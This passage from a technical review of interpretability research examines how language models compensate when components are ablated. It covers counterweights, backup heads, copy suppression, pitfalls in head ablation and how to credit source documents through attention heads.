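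$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\bigl(a(x) - a(x')\bigr).$$

Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, a dose of 1 leaves the activation at 6. A dose of 0 sets it to 4, which doesn't distinguish the statements, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2, the partner's value.

At each dose, the researchers measured what a later neuron, or another fixed direction in which a component writes, was contributing. They replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, where they had given the core the opposite change, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution $E_r$ means that direction $r$ supports the correct verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes the verdict. Between doses of −1 and 1, they found that the contribution followed roughly a straight line:

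$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

The term $\text{own}_r$, fitted separately for true and false statements, is what the direction contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict. The slope $\gamma_r$, called the gain, measures how strongly the direction responds to the core and is the same for true and false statements. Directions with a negative slope, called counterweights, move against the core, and directions with a positive slope, called relays, move with it.

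Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 directions later in the network than the core, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. The slope differed reliably from zero in 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested them at ½ and −½, where the typical error was 9% of a direction's range of response and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

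This could look like self-repair. Suppose the later component in the opening example has an own contribution of −0.5 and a gain of −1.5. It contributes −2 in the ordinary run, where the dose is 1, −0.5 at a dose of 0, and +1 at a dose of −1. An ablation that amounts to a dose of 0 would seem to trigger 1.5 of compensation, and one that amounts to −1 would seem to trigger 3, but the component responds to its input in the same way in all three cases. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation releases an opposition that was already present, rather than switching on a repair mechanism.

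Researchers rarely know what dose an ablation gives. In the example with activations of 6 and 2, setting the neuron to zero gives the true statement a dose of −2, which goes beyond a full swap. It gives the false statement a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the ablation was supposed to remove. Replacing an activation with its average over a balanced dataset gives a dose of 0 on average, but the dose for a single pair can be far from 0 if its two activations are close together, and in the experiment it reached an absolute value of 5.1. Replacing the activation with one from a randomly chosen statement gives a dose near 1 if that statement has the same verdict and near −1 if it has the opposite verdict.

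*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves a related result for an idealized model whose components don't respond to one another. In that model, patching a component measures how its contribution differs between two inputs, while deleting it measures its whole contribution to one input. Suppose our head contributes +3 when the local history gives 1932 and −3 when it gives 1937, and everything else contributes a fixed 1. With a history that gives 1932, the margin is 4. Patching in the head's output from the 1937 prompt lowers the margin to −2 and changes the answer, but deleting the head lowers it only to 1. Everything else still contributes 1 in both cases, so this gap is not self-repair, though someone might mistake it for that.

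### One mechanism or several

The dose account could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed. If each replacement gives a different dose, the measured compensation will vary even when every gain stays fixed. Ahmad and colleagues also found that a direction's gain tended to be larger when its input weights aligned more closely with the core's output weights (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models). This suggests that the connection existed before anyone intervened. However, the same alignment predicted a direction's contribution in the ordinary run about as well as it predicted the gain, and it doesn't predict the gain's sign.

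A negative gain doesn't by itself show that a component opposed the answer in the ordinary run. A component with an own contribution of 1.5 and a gain of −1.5 would contribute nothing at a dose of 1 and 1.5 at a dose of 0. It counts as a counterweight, but in an ablation experiment it would look like a silent backup. We can call compensation a release of opposition only if the component's contribution in the ordinary run is also negative. Some of the directions in the study met both conditions, and others had almost no effect until the researchers changed the core.

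The straight-line fit is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because the test doses lay between the doses used for fitting. The result shows that the response is smooth, but not that a line describes it better than any similar curve. The response flattened beyond a dose of −1. Ahmad and colleagues tested the main law on one task with a one-word answer, and they kept only pairs that the model judged correctly. They also chose directions with readable links to truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere. The prompts contained no documents that established the facts, so the verdicts relied mainly on knowledge stored in the model's weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show how models respond when they lose information from a document.

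Their closest task to copying was indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the law, and all seven acted as counterweights. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that has almost no connection to the core in the ordinary run and becomes active only after an ablation.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied that possibility in the same model and task in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Deleting the three name movers changed the margin, originally 2.57, by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Deleting both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

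Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant component from any method that examines one component at a time in the intact model. So they delete each candidate head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and look for heads whose deletion has a larger effect when the name movers are gone. This method ranked known backups above other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they deleted the name movers and also froze the heads they had found at their original outputs, the margin fell sharply, so those heads were doing much of the compensating.

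This result is consistent with the straight-line law, since a head can have little effect at a dose of 1 and still respond steadily as the dose falls. But it means that looking for negative contributions in an ordinary run will miss some compensating components. Standing opposition seems to explain part of self-repair. The evidence that it explains nearly all self-repair comes mostly from the true-or-false task.

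### How much opposition an ordinary run contains

Ahmad and colleagues cite Oskin (2026) in *Through the Looking Glass*. Oskin added up the positive and negative contributions of individual feed-forward neurons and attention-head channels to the predicted token's logit in 18 models. In the median model, the negative contributions totaled seven times the net contribution. For example, positive contributions of 16 and negative ones of 14 would leave a net of 2.

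Despite this much cancellation, Oskin found no sign that the model systematically suppresses particular answers. He compared pairs of positions in text where the last four tokens were the same but earlier context led the model to confident, different predictions. The losing token still had a positive net contribution in at least 95% of pairs, so the winning token had received more support. Deleting the eight components that most opposed the losing token made the model choose it in only 8% to 26% of pairs, and the same would have happened with any other token. Oskin attributes most of the cancellation to how the model carries and organizes information in the residual stream.

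A negative contribution also doesn't show that a component will respond when another is deleted. Oskin tested this separately on a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small. Deleting the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest contributions lowered the token's logit by only 42% to 50% of the amount predicted from their direct contributions. Changes in the remaining components and the final rescaling offset the rest of the predicted drop.

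In some of the models in the same study, using the margin instead of the raw logit changed whether a deletion appeared to help or harm the token in up to 45% of cases.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, kept a full account of where compensation came from when they deleted heads that copy names from the prompt. They write the fall in the margin as

$$H = D - R - B - N,$$

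where $D$ is the direct contribution lost with the deleted heads, $R$ is the reduction in copy suppression, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final rescaling. With ten heads deleted from GPT-2 XL, the three kinds of compensation came to 0.97. Reduced suppression supplied 0.32, other components 0.51 and rescaling the rest. The 0.51 may include both backups that became active and further opposition that weakened, because $B$ doesn't separate them.

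Compensation depended strongly on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models, all trained on the same text, at the point where the deleted heads' direct contributions totaled 0.5. The 410-million-parameter model compensated by about 0.55, so its margin rose slightly. The 12-billion-parameter model compensated by only about 0.12, so its margin fell by about 0.38. One reason is that copy suppression in the ordinary run amounted to about 25% of the smaller model's margin and 5% of the larger one's.

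The gap between direct attribution and ablation may therefore be smaller in large models than the early work on GPT-2 suggests, at least for copying names. But McGrath and colleagues found strong compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model when they ablated whole layers on factual questions, so we can't predict the amount of compensation from model size alone.

### Controls for removing a head

Even without compensation, an ablation can give the wrong answer if the software removes the wrong thing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) examines a common mistake of this kind, using GPT-2 Small. An attention layer joins its heads' outputs and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Existing software set a slice of the result to zero after the mixing, which removes part of many heads' output instead of all of one head's. The correct method sets the head's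 slice to zero before the mixing.

Huang compared the two methods on a task in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the measured effects had a correlation of only 0.057. No head was among the five most important according to both methods.

The outcome measure must also be able to change when a head is deleted. GPT-2 Small answered 99.5% of the copying questions correctly, so deleting a head could greatly lower the probability of the correct answer without changing many answers. Its accuracy on addition problems was already zero and could not fall. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer. This averaged −0.83 on the copying task, equivalent to a probability of about 0.44, so it could rise or fall.

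Huang chose the five most important heads using one half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Using the same examples for both steps would have exaggerated the heads' effects, since some would have been chosen by chance. Deleting one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average. The average drop was 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random draws of either kind reached 0.412.

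These controls show that the five heads matter more than most for the copying task, but not that they specialize in copying. When Huang subtracted each head's effect on the addition problems, the advantage over random heads was no longer statistically reliable (p = 0.078), and it weakened further in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads were in the first two layers, so deleting them may disrupt processing that many tasks need.

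Huang deleted the heads one at a time and averaged the effects, so the experiment can't detect two heads that compensate for each other. It also used only zero ablation, which can disturb the model by very uneven amounts. A fuller test would add the joint deletions that Gong and colleagues used and compare several replacement values.

### Crediting a document through its readers

Whether the local history is as important as the heads that copy "1932" from it depends on the kind of compensation. Suppose the local history affects the margin only through the copying head and the later component from the opening example.

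| Measure | If the later component suppresses the copy | If the later component is a backup copier |
|---|---|---|
| Copying head's direct effect | 3 | 3 |
| Fall in margin without the head | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in margin without the document | 1 | 3 |

When a second head suppresses the copied year, removing the document removes both the copying and the suppression, so the margin falls by 1. Direct attribution to the copying head therefore overstates the document's effect. When the second head is instead a backup, removing the document leaves neither head anything to copy, and the margin falls by 3. Deleting only the first head understates the document's effect because the backup still copies the year, much as deleting one of two documents that give the same year understates their combined effect.

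Summing the contributions of all heads, not only those that support the answer, can correct the first error. A copy-suppression head attends back to "1932" in the local history, so its −2 counts toward that document's total, which falls from 3 to 1. If a feed-forward layer does the suppressing, the −2 arises at the final position and doesn't count toward any document, so a sum over attention heads still gives the local history 3.

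AT2 learns a coefficient for each head's attention from the effects of blocking whole sources, so it can account for compensation that happens regularly. But the coefficients are the same for every prompt, while the amount of compensation varies. The results for different sizes of Pythia also suggest that researchers shouldn't apply an estimate of compensation from one model to another.

Before claiming that a document influenced an answer through particular heads, a researcher should choose the heads on one set of prompts and test them on another, with random heads from the same layers as a control. The test should remove the suspected backups, both separately and together with the main heads, and compare the fall in the margin with the fall caused by removing the document. In the backup case, deleting both copying heads lowers the margin by 3, the same as removing the document, whereas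 deleting either one alone lowers it by at most 1.
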